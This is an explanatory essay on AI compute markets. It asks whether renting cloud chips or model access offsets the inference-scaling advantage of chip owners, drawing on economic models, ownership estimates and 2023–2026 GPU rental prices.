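# Renting AI compute: whether cloud markets cancel the inference advantage of those who own the chips

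## What does it mean to rent AI reasoning, and who owns the chips?

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised chips in data centres. Most people and companies that use these systems rent computing power, or "compute", instead of owning the chips. They can pay a cloud company by the hour to use chips, or pay an AI company for each word that a model reads and writes. In both cases, someone else buys, houses and powers the chips.

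Control of chips has mattered more since the autumn of 2024, when developers began to improve answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question. The same chips can now produce either many quick answers or fewer, better ones, so whoever has the most chips can produce the most good answers. This could let the owners of AI chips out-reason everybody else. The rental market may reduce that advantage, because a university or a start-up can buy reasoning by the hour without owning chips. How much it does so depends a good deal on what exactly is for rent and who controls the chips today.

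### Inference and inference scaling

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until its output is good. After that the weights stay fixed. Inference is running the finished model to get output, and longer replies use more compute. Providers measure length in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Inference scaling means spending more compute on each task when running a model, to get a better result. A model may write out pages of working before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep an attempt that passes some check. OpenAI brought the method to wide notice in September 2024 with its o1 model. The company published a chart showing that o1 scored higher on a difficult mathematics benchmark when it had more compute per question. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, reprints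 that chart alongside one from the ARC Prize, a contest built on puzzles, where the scores of several OpenAI models rise as the cost per task grows by three orders of magnitude. The most expensive model on that chart is o3, from December 2024, which could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the smallest of the company's reasoning models. Some of the rise presumably comes from o3 being a better model, not only from the extra compute. The o1 chart is cleaner evidence because it shows the same model throughout.

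Ord cites an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that ten times more inference compute on a task can improve performance about as much as three to ten times more compute in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But the gains often flatten after a few orders of magnitude, and more spending won't get past the plateau without research and engineering. Extra inference helps most when solutions can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and on problems that would take a person a long time. A user can spend a thousand times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple query. Pre-training doesn't allow this, because a larger model costs more on every task.

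Anyone with a fixed number of chips must trade the number of tasks they complete for more inference compute on each one. If each task takes *k* times as much compute, the same chips complete 1/*k* as many tasks in a day. With a hundredfold increase, a company can use its new model for only 1% as many tasks as it could with an equally capable model that needed no extra inference.

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them on any suitable machine. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic with their leading models, keep the weights secret and sell only the output. Open-weight models are no longer second-rate for some purposes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an experiment in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent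 versions of the Firefox browser without human input, at a cost of about $1,000 per version.

### Ord's argument

In his October 2025 report for GovAI, an AI policy research centre, Ord supposes that training compute levels off at around the scale of GPT-5, OpenAI's model of that year, while developers increase the compute they use per task a hundredfold. In that scenario, someone who stole the weights of a leading model would save little, because they would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for all the inference, which at scale is most of the expense. Open-weight models would lose some of their importance for the same reason, since a free download that needs vast compute to perform well is of limited use to someone who has none. Ord concludes that it would matter less who has the weights and more who obtains the inference compute.

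Ord also concludes that inference scaling makes access to AI less equal. When performance depended mainly on pre-training, customers at every price got much the same model, but now users who can pay for more compute get more capable AI. He notes that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference.

How far this argument holds depends on where the extra inference is used. Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which serves a customer's request, from inference during training. A developer can run a model at great expense to produce excellent answers, then train a new model to give answers of that quality cheaply. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play by repeating this cycle. If language models improve mainly in this way, customers may still pay modest amounts per good answer, but the expensive reasoning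 happens inside the company, and outsiders benefit only when the company releases the result. In 2025 Ord thought it unclear whether the cycle would work for language models, and progress since then hasn't settled the question. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of general capability in November 2026, above the earlier trend, but an overall score doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer reasoning.

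A further complication is that people with small budgets can concentrate their spending on a few tasks. Ord raises this as a danger, because someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a handful of tasks and may be able to afford a great deal of inference on each. The same is true of harmless work. A mathematician with a thousandth of a company's budget can spend as much on one problem as the company spends on each of a thousand, but can't work on all thousand. So if compute is for sale on equal terms, a larger budget more reliably buys answers to more problems than a better answer to any one of them, at least until a single problem would use up the whole of the smaller budget.

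Ord uses the word "obtains" in his conclusion, so his claim is about access and money, and it leaves open whether anyone has to own chips. The customer on OpenAI's most expensive plan owns none, and OpenAI itself owns hardly any.

### What one can rent, and from whom

The term "renting AI compute" covers two quite different products. The more basic is chip rental, or infrastructure as a service. The renter rents machines with AI chips, usually by the GPU-hour (one chip for one hour), and decides what runs on them. That could be an open-weight model, a modified version of one, or the renter's own model. The renter also decides how long the model reasons, how many copies run at once, and whether to use the machines for training instead. The renter has to supply the model and the engineering, and pays even if the chips sit idle.

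The alternative to renting chips is to pay for access to a model. A provider runs the model on chips it has already arranged and charges per token. The renter writes the request and, with many models, sets the model's reasoning effort. The provider decides everything else, including which models it offers, how fast they run, how many requests a customer may send, and when it retires old versions. Access is much easier for a small actor to buy, because the renter pays only for the tokens each question uses. It is also the only lawful way to use a model whose developer keeps the weights secret, so someone who rents bare chips normally has to use a model with open weights.

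The companies that sell AI compute and model access have overlapping roles. The largest are the hyperscalers, the biggest general cloud companies. Epoch AI counts Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle among them, although it noted earlier in 2026 that Meta had no cloud division and used its chips itself. Neoclouds are newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data centre capacity by Epoch AI's count, and there are dozens of others, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Microsoft takes some capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, so those customers may be using chips that Microsoft doesn't own. The smallest sellers use marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where hosts may be small data centres or individuals with a few spare machines. AI companies like OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models directly, and the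 hyperscalers sell access to those models and to open-weight ones.

A single request can therefore involve several firms. Suppose a customer uses Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud. Amazon typically owns the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic pays for the compute, counts the customer's full payment as its own revenue and gives Amazon a share. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, by contrast, OpenAI did not pay for the compute and until 2026 recorded only a 20% share of the revenue. Epoch AI adds that a developer may lack operational control over such capacity and be unable to move it from serving customers to research. A helpful test of who controls a chip is who can switch it to other work.

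Contracts for chips come in three main forms. With on-demand rental, the customer can start whenever a machine is free and stop at any time. Spot rental is cheaper than on-demand because the provider can take the machine back at short notice, so it suits work that survives interruption, such as many independent attempts at the same problem. With a reserved contract, the customer commits to a fixed term, often one to three years, and pays whether or not the chips are busy. In return, the customer gets assured capacity, generally at a lower hourly price than on-demand.

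The biggest reserved contracts are little like buying from a price list, because even a very rich renter has to wait for someone to build the data centre. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion for capacity through 2031, and to pay Google $10 billion over six years. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta's spending on the CoreWeave contract in early 2026 was at most about a third of its eventual annual rate.

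### Owners and holders

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Such figures are calculated in H100-equivalents, which convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s according to how many 8-bit operations it can perform per second. This reflects a chip's rated speed, and its actual speed varies with the work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips of its own design. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. That figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

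The distribution of compute by location differs from its distribution by owner. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global compute since 2022 has been placed in the United States and about 10% in China, regardless of who owns it.

The ownership shares are a year old and may be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and that the amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both estimates are right, buyers have taken delivery of more compute during 2026 than in all previous years combined, and the shares could have moved by several points in either direction. Epoch AI also uses "owner" loosely. It assigns chips informally to the company that controls them, even where outside investors hold part of the data centre. When an AI developer rents from a cloud company, the chips count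 as the cloud company's.

That last rule hides the developers who use the chips most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides a second set of estimates, covering the compute that five leading AI developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The right-hand column adds the hardware's main owners.

| Developer | Compute in use, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
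|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the time, and its AI laboratory used less than half of them. Much of the rest was used to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI owned almost no chips but probably had more compute for its models than Meta's laboratory did, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. Similarly, around half of Google's AI compute went to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. A company that owns many chips evidently does not always use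 them for frontier AI, and a developer can reach the frontier on rented chips.

The five developers don't use the whole supply, either. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that all five together probably had under half. The rest goes to smaller AI companies, open-weight models, recommendation systems, scientific work and other uses. He expects the gap between the developers' share and the total supply to close. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started from 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world's stock, they would use about 80% of it within five years. He offers this as a naive illustration, but it matters to small renters, who depend on the compute that large ones leave.

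It is useful to distinguish a chip's owner from its compute holder, meaning whoever decides what the chip runs, whether through ownership or a long contract. Anthropic is the clearest case of a holder that owns little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the leases cover many years and the equipment figure covers only six months. Even so, Anthropic relies mainly on renting. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

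Such contracts give a company control of computing capacity for a fixed term and commit it to paying for that term. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion even if it leaves the capacity idle: about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. The payments fall due only as the clouds deliver the capacity. Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. An owner runs much the same risk of paying for chips that nobody wants to use. But when a contract ends, the owner keeps the machines and can choose another tenant or none, while the renter has to negotiate again, perhaps with a cloud company that competes with it in AI. Anthropic seems to want to become more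 like an owner. It plans to set up its own data centres as part of the spending described by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

"Renter" thus covers both a company with commitments in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a graduate student with a credit card. Comparing an owner with the student would confuse the effect of ownership with the effect of wealth. The question of whether the market cancels the advantage of ownership therefore has two parts: what an owner can do with inference that a renter with the same money cannot, and what a renter with little money can do at all.

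## In theory, does a rental market cancel the advantage of ownership?

In a perfect rental market, standard economic theory implies that ownership makes no difference to who uses the chips. Owning chips makes a company richer, but an equally rich company without them could run the same work by renting. A renter with little money fares much worse. Both results come from simple models, and the first depends on conditions that the market for AI compute may not meet.

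### Why ownership might not matter

The argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) considers a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. Suppose a third steer would destroy crops worth $3. If the law holds the cattle-raiser responsible, he must pay the farmer $3 if he keeps the steer. If the law doesn't, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to give it up, and he forgoes that money by refusing. The steer costs him $3 either way, so the law affects who pays whom but not how many animals he keeps.

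The same reasoning applies to chips. A company that uses its own chip gives up the rent it could have collected, and a company that rents the chip pays that rent. Either company should use the chip only for work worth more than the rent. If bargaining costs nothing, the chips therefore go to whoever places the highest monetary value on using them, regardless of who owns them. Coase noted that the bargain still affects the distribution of income and wealth. The owner of the chips keeps the rental income, so unequal ownership of chips leads to unequal income.

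A related argument from business strategy casts doubt on whether the owner gains even that. Barney (1986), in *Strategic Factor Markets*, analysed the markets where firms buy the resources their strategies require. Foss (2006), in *More on Strategic Factor Markets*, restates the point that a firm gains a competitive advantage only if it buys at least some inputs for less than their net present value. A company that pays full value for its chips has spent in advance everything they will earn, so it has no lasting edge over a company that rents them at full value.

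On this view, the companies that gain are those that bought a resource before others understood its value. *The Economics of Strategic Opportunity* says an opportunity exists when a resource's price doesn't reflect its value in its best use. Inference scaling looks like such a case, because it gave existing chips a valuable new use in 2024, and anyone who saw it coming could have bought chips at prices that reflected the old uses. But that gain comes from foresight or luck, and the buyer could earn it as easily by renting the chips out as by using them.

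MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* applies similar reasoning to AI as a whole, arguing that every company will be able to get AI, that hardware will become more widely available, and that a resource every company has can't give any of them an advantage. This seems right about access to a given model but less convincing about inference, because companies with the same model can still differ in how much reasoning they can afford. Some resources, such as a reputation for reliability, also can't be bought, and the skill of running a hundred thousand chips together may be nearly as hard to buy.

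### A model of keeping and renting

A small model makes the argument easier to test. A company owns 100,000 identical chips and decides each hour how many to keep for its own work and how many to rent out. The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy. The company does its most profitable work first, so each additional chip it keeps earns less than the one before. The *q*-th chip is worth

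*v*(*q*) = 20 − 0.0002*q* dollars an hour.

The 20 is roughly what the first chip adds to the company's hourly profit, after electricity. The 0.0002 means that this value falls by one dollar for every 5,000 chips, so the last of the 100,000 chips would add nothing. The market rent is 11 dollars an hour after costs, and the company can rent out as many chips as it likes at that price.

The company should keep a chip as long as the chip earns at least $11 an hour inside the company. Setting 20 − 0.0002*q* = 11 gives *q* = 45,000, so it keeps 45,000 chips and rents out 55,000. The chips it keeps earn an average of $15.50 each, or $697,500 an hour, and the others bring in $605,000 in rent, for a total of $1,302,500. If the company kept every chip, they would earn an average of $10 each, or $1,000,000 an hour in total, which is $302,500 less.

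A second company has the same opportunities and plenty of money but owns no chips. It also wants every chip that earns it at least $11 an hour, so it rents 45,000 and does exactly the same work as the owner. After paying $495,000 an hour in rent, it has $202,500 left. The owner is ahead by $1.1 million an hour, which is the rent on 100,000 chips. If the owner paid full value for its chips, that income only pays back the purchase.

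The model leaves out a good deal. It covers a single hour, in which the company knows what every chip will earn and can switch chips between its own work and a tenant's at no cost. In practice, a company that rents out chips for three years can't be sure what it will need in the second year, so it might keep some in reserve. The model also puts no value on secrecy or on the knowledge a company gains by running its own machines. The rent stays at 11 dollars no matter how many chips the company offers, which is reasonable for a small seller but not for one of the largest.

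### Market power, credit and contracts

A seller with market power has a reason to hold chips back even if it has nothing against its tenants. Suppose the company is so large that the rent falls by a dollar for every 10,000 chips it adds to the rental market, and that the rent would be 11 dollars if it offered 55,000. It now does best by renting out only 41,250 chips, at about 12.38 dollars each, and keeping 58,750. Renting out one more chip would bring in 12.38 dollars but reduce the total rent from the others by about 4.13 dollars. The net gain would be 8.25 dollars, the same as the chip earns inside the company.

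The level of competition differs between chips, cloud compute and model access. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, reports that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips, and that every provider had less than a fifth of the use of frontier models in July 2026. A near-monopoly in chip manufacture raises costs for owners and renters alike, so it doesn't by itself favour owners. The number of companies with chips to let matters more to a renter, and the five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. A customer who pays for model access can choose among several developers, though those developers may be renting from the same few clouds.

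The second company in the model also needed money before it earned any. Its 45,000 chips would cost about $4.3 billion a year in rent. Someone should be willing to lend it the money if its plans are good, but lenders can't easily tell good plans from bad ones. An owner can offer its chips as collateral, whereas a renter has nothing to hand over once it has used the hours it paid for.

A lender may also have a stake in one of the competing companies. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) describes a model by Cestone and White in which a financier learns to assess a line of business by backing one venture, and is then tempted to fund its competitors. If the financier holds shares in the first venture, it has less reason to fund them, because their gains come partly at its expense. A cloud company with a stake in an AI developer would have a similar reason to be less generous to that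 developer's rivals, even if it built no models itself.

Another difficulty is that contracts take effort to make and enforce. Coase himself called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. People have to find a partner, negotiate, draw up an agreement and check that the other side keeps to it, and they will trade only if the gain exceeds those costs. He saw the firm as a way to avoid them, since a manager can reassign resources by instruction without striking a new bargain each time. Likewise, someone who owns a large tract of land can decide how to use every part of it without negotiating with anybody.

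An owner can move 10,000 chips from customer service to research in an afternoon, while a renter may need the provider's permission. A renter also depends on the provider to deliver the machines on time and at the promised speed. If the provider fails to do so, a court may award damages a year later, but the renter will have gone without the computing power it needed. Renting is therefore a worse substitute for ownership the more the renter's plans depend on terms that are hard to write down or enforce.

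### When the tenant is a rival

Now suppose the tenants compete with the owner, so each chip it rents to them costs it 3 dollars an hour in lost business. The rent is still 11 dollars an hour, but the owner gains only 8. Setting 20 − 0.0002*q* = 8 gives *q* = 60,000, so the owner keeps 60,000 chips, 15,000 more than before, and rents out 40,000. It uses the extra chips for work that earns between 8 and 11 dollars an hour per chip, though tenants would have paid 11.

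This adjustment has a precedent in auction theory. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, studied sales that harm people other than the buyer. They note that a seller who suffers from the sale receives the price minus the harm, just as the owner here receives 11 minus 3. They focus mainly on the harm that a sale to one potential buyer does to the others. When that harm is much larger than the value of the object, the seller earns most by keeping the object and collecting payments from those who fear a sale. Their example was Ukraine, which received aid from the United States and debt relief from Russia as it gave up its nuclear arsenal. An owner of chips could in principle do something similar by charging one customer extra to keep capacity away from another.

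The 3 dollars are not necessarily an advantage of ownership, because a rich renter that fears the same competitors might hire extra chips to keep those competitors from using them. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) shows that the amount a buyer is willing to pay can include the value of keeping a good from others. If every chip the renter hires is one fewer for its competitors, it will pay up to 3 dollars more than the chip earns, and it too will end up with 60,000 chips.

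A renter loses out if it competes with the owner. An owner who can get 11 dollars from a harmless tenant will want 14 from a competitor, because renting to it does the owner harm. At 14 dollars, a competitor with the same opportunities as the owner would rent 30,000 chips instead of the 45,000 it would have rented at the ordinary price. Even a wealthy competitor faces this disadvantage unless it can find another seller that doesn't see it as a threat.

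That exception matters because refusing a competitor protects the owner only if the competitor cannot get the chip elsewhere. If it can rent the same chip from someone else at the same price, it will take the same business anyway, and the owner will have given up the rent for nothing. The right figure to subtract from the rent is therefore the loss the owner avoids by refusing. If competitors can replace two out of every three chips the owner withholds, that loss averages 1 dollar per chip, not 3.

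| Loss avoided by refusing one chip | Net gain from renting it out | Chips kept | Chips rented out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $11 | 45,000 | 55,000 |
| $1 | $10 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| $3 | $8 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| $11 | $0 | 100,000 | 0 |

With these numbers, the owner stops renting altogether only when the loss it avoids is as large as the whole rent.

### Foreclosure

Economists call it foreclosure when a firm that dominates the supply of an essential input denies competitors proper access to it to gain power in a neighbouring market. Rey and Tirole define an input as essential if competitors who are refused access can't cheaply duplicate it. They cite the computer reservation systems that major US airlines built. Smaller airlines had to pay a high price for access, and the systems showed their flights in poor positions on travel agents' screens.

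Chicago School economists doubted that foreclosure made sense. If one company controls an input that everybody needs, it can take the whole monopoly profit through the input's price. It therefore gains nothing by driving its customers out of business, and may lose money if some of them are more efficient than its own business or offer something different.

Rey and Tirole reply that the company may be unable to collect that profit while it supplies several competing customers. In a numerical version of their model, a sole supplier sells to two firms that make the same product, using one unit of input for each unit of output. The profit on each unit, in dollars, is 12 minus the total number of units sold. Total profit is largest, at $36, when six units are sold. The supplier could sell three units to each firm and charge them $36 in total. But once one firm has agreed to take three, the supplier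 can do better by secretly selling four and a half units to the other firm. This lowers the price and hurts the firm that has already signed.

Both firms foresee this and refuse to pay so much. In the outcome Rey and Tirole consider most plausible, each buys four units and the total profit is $32. With ten firms, total profit would be about $12. If the supplier owns one of the firms and sells only to it, the supplier has no reason to undercut itself and recovers the full $36. Foreclosure then protects a monopoly profit that the supplier would otherwise compete away, and final customers pay more.

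All of this assumes a bottleneck, and rented chips don't fit the definition well as long as many companies offer similar machines. Rey and Tirole also examine a supplier whose competitors offer a more expensive alternative. If the supplier owns one of the downstream firms, it still sells to the others, because otherwise they would buy from a competitor. It can charge them up to the cost of that alternative, so they buy less and its own firm sells more. For compute, this makes expensive access more likely than outright refusal.

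A reputation for excluding competitors can also hurt a supplier, because customers who expect to be cut off may design their products around another company's technology. Rey and Tirole use this to explain why AT&T gave up its equipment business in 1995. The regional telephone companies were major buyers of its equipment and were about to become its competitors, so they might have started buying elsewhere. A chip owner faces the same risk if its tenants have to adapt their software to its hardware. And if it drives away all tenants but one, it has to bargain with that one from a weaker position.

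Model access gives a provider a less conspicuous option, which is to serve its competitors badly. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a provider that sells access to its AI model and also has its own application built on it. Without changing the price, it can give rival applications slower responses, lower limits or fewer features. In Besanson's model it does so when

*α* · *m* · *s*₀ · [(1 − *s*₀) + *s*] > *p* · *ρ* · *η* / *q*.

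The left side is the business the provider wins by making its own application better than the others. It grows with *α*, the share of an application's quality that comes from inference, and with *m*, the profit margin on the provider's own application. The provider's application has market share *s*₀, and each rival has market share *s*. The right side is the access revenue the provider loses. The access price is *p*, *ρ* is the probability that a rival buys access, *q* is the quality of service it gets, and *η* measures how readily rivals leave when that quality falls.

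A high *η* protects renters. Besanson observes that software that sends requests to whichever model is available makes switching easier, which weakens a provider's incentive to discriminate. The danger is greatest for a company that has built its product around one model's particular features. His theoretical model has only one provider, so it includes competition between providers only through *η*. It shows when a provider would have an incentive to give poor service, but it is not evidence that any provider does so.

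### What a poor renter gets

Even if every condition held, the market would do little for someone without money. A research team with an $11,000 grant can rent 1,000 GPU-hours at $11 each. That is more computing than it would get if it had to buy a machine, and it may be enough for one hard problem. The owner's 100,000 chips supply that much in 36 seconds. If the rent doubles, the team gets only 500 hours. A team with no grant can't rent any, however useful its work would be to everyone else.

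A market assigns chips to those willing and able to pay for them, and "most valuable" in Coase's result means most valuable in money. A company that expects to earn $12 from an hour of computing outbids a scientist who can pay $6, even if the scientist's work would produce benefits worth $100 to the public. Nobody in the model pays for those benefits, so they don't affect who gets the chip.

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective …?*, works out when this is a serious failing. In his model, a person facing price *p* buys

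*x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*.

The constants *A* and *B* are the same for everybody. The person's need, compared with the average, is *ε*, and *λ* is how much an extra dollar matters to that person, which is more for the poor. In the ideal distribution, each person would get the average amount plus *ε*, regardless of income. Weitzman measures how far the market and an equal ration for everyone each fall short of this, using the average squared error. The error of an equal ration is the variance of needs, V(*ε*), since it ignores them. The market's error is *B*²*p*²V(*λ*), since it responds to income as well as need. The market does better if

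V(*ε*) > *B*²*p*²V(*λ*).

If V(*ε*) is 4 and both *B* and V(*λ*) are 1, the market does better than equal rations at a price of 1 and worse at a price of 3. Prices are therefore a poor guide to need when incomes are very unequal, especially when the good is expensive. Both conditions hold when a graduate student bids for compute against a company with billions of dollars to spend. But needs for compute also differ enormously. Equal rations would give most people chips they had no use for and leave far too few for the small number who needed thousands, so Weitzman's result gives little support to equal rationing of compute.

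In the model, money can make up for a team's lack of chips. A team given 100 chips could rent them out for $1,100 an hour, and a team given $1,100 an hour could rent the same 100 chips. With a perfect rental market, a team should not care which it gets. Economists often defend market prices on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but Weitzman objects that the compensation is "practically never paid".

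## How much reasoning can a small budget rent?

If renting chips can replace owning them, a small actor's capabilities depend on how much computing it can buy. In late November 2026, $10,000 rented one Nvidia H100 for a little over 3,200 hours. The same amount spent on model access bought about 15 billion tokens at the average market price. That could be enough for roughly ten tasks as hard as breaking into a current web browser, or hundreds of thousands of easy ones. By comparison, Anthropic spends $10,000 on compute and infrastructure about every eight seconds.

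### Rents since 2023

The H100 has the longest price record of the chips now in wide use for AI. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month about their contract prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* presents these alongside on-demand prices and a composite index that averages rents across the market. The ranges below leave out the cheapest quarter and the most expensive quarter of prices.

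| Period | One-year contract, $ per GPU-hour | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | n/a | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
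| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | sold out | n/a |

Rents fell almost continuously until the autumn of 2025, and the composite index lost 57% in about two years. The price of a one-year H100 contract then rose by almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Both prices are midpoints of the ranges in the table. Most people in the market had expected rents to keep falling, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, do the same work more cheaply.

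SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to both demand and supply. Companies had begun to run many AI agents at once on long tasks, and people were generating images and video in bulk. Meanwhile, some kinds of memory were becoming four or five times as expensive as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies put off installing new machines. By March, some owners were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before, despite the chips' age.

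SemiAnalysis also argued that rents could rise much further before they discouraged buyers, since it put the value of AI tools at five to ten times their cost. This may be true of a company that sells what the tools produce, but not of a university group with a fixed grant.

Rents were still rising in the autumn. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds was 4.6% higher than thirty days earlier. The H200, essentially an H100 with more memory, became much more expensive than the H100. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金*, in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報, 2026), quotes an H200 price of $6.53 an hour on 24 November from Ornn, which compiles indexes from completed deals. That was 16% below its high earlier in the month, which must have been nearly $7.80.

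Other chips had also become cheaper by then. Ornn's price for the B200 was 8.8% below its November high, and the B300 had lost about 24% since the middle of October. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply that was testing the assumption that demand for Nvidia's chips was insatiable. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises The Information's coverage, reports that some long leases had become 30% to 40% cheaper within a few weeks, and that server makers were cutting prices and shortening delivery times to clear their stock.

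Some of the surplus came from renters. On 3 December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported, citing brokers, that AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload servers they had committed to. One of the sellers had signed for more capacity than it could use. It was hardly selling in distress, since, as Faisal notes, it earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business. A broker expected more AI companies to rent out their chips between training runs.

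Some rental prices were rising. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to 28 November, the B200's implied price rose to $9.52 an hour and the B300's fell to $10.85. The H100 and H200 also became more expensive. These gains don't necessarily conflict with the reports of collapsing leases. The price of a three-year lease depends on what people expect a chip to earn in 2028 and 2029, while next week's rent depends on demand that week. Buyers may have become less afraid of a future shortage without having less work to run now.

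By the start of December, long leases had become much cheaper, while short-term rents had fallen from their peaks and then partly rebounded. A small actor seldom signs a three-year lease, so it may have to wait for others to resell the surplus.

### Why the indexes disagree

Published prices for renting an H100 vary. EconoTimes compared two for mid-October and found that completed rentals went for $2.74 an hour, while advertised on-demand rates had a median of $3.53, which is 29% higher.

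The two figures cover different rentals, so the gap of about a fifth between them isn't necessarily the discount that renters negotiate. The transaction index gives more weight to customers who rent more, and they presumably get discounts. The other figure is the median of 36 listings from 34 providers, and it counts each listing equally, however much business the provider does. EconoTimes also warns that the two measures cover different periods. Someone who wants one machine for a weekend will probably pay closer to the advertised rate.

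Advertised rates also lag behind demand. According to SemiAnalysis, a provider of on-demand chips usually keeps its price unchanged for a long time. When demand rises, more of its machines fill up at the old price, and it raises the price only once it is confident that they will stay full. An index of such prices can therefore stay flat while the market tightens. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80, while its one-year contract price rose by more than a third.

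The way the composite is built makes it slower still. It gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, excludes sudden jumps that look implausible, temporarily carries forward a provider's last price when a new one is missing, and blends in new survey results gradually. These choices protect the index against data errors, but a renter who consulted it in March 2026 would have seen no sign of a shortage.

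H100 prices can also differ because of how the chips are connected. The $2.74 figure is for the SXM version, whose chips exchange data faster than the plug-in cards do. This speed matters when a model is too large for one chip and has to be split across several, because the chips must pass intermediate results to one another for every token. SemiAnalysis notes that some of the largest models run best on a system that links 72 of Nvidia's newest chips, while older H100s can still be the better value for training.

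The B200 figures are further apart in dollars than the H100 figures, but the proportional gap is much the same. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, from another company that sells price data, puts the B200's rent at $6.94 an hour on 21 November. Subtracting the week's 4.7% rise from EconoTimes' figure for 28 November gives about $9.09 for 21 November, which is $2.15, or 31%, higher. Rents can differ even more between sellers. In the spring, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s, even for spot rental.

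### The cost of renting briefly and in small amounts

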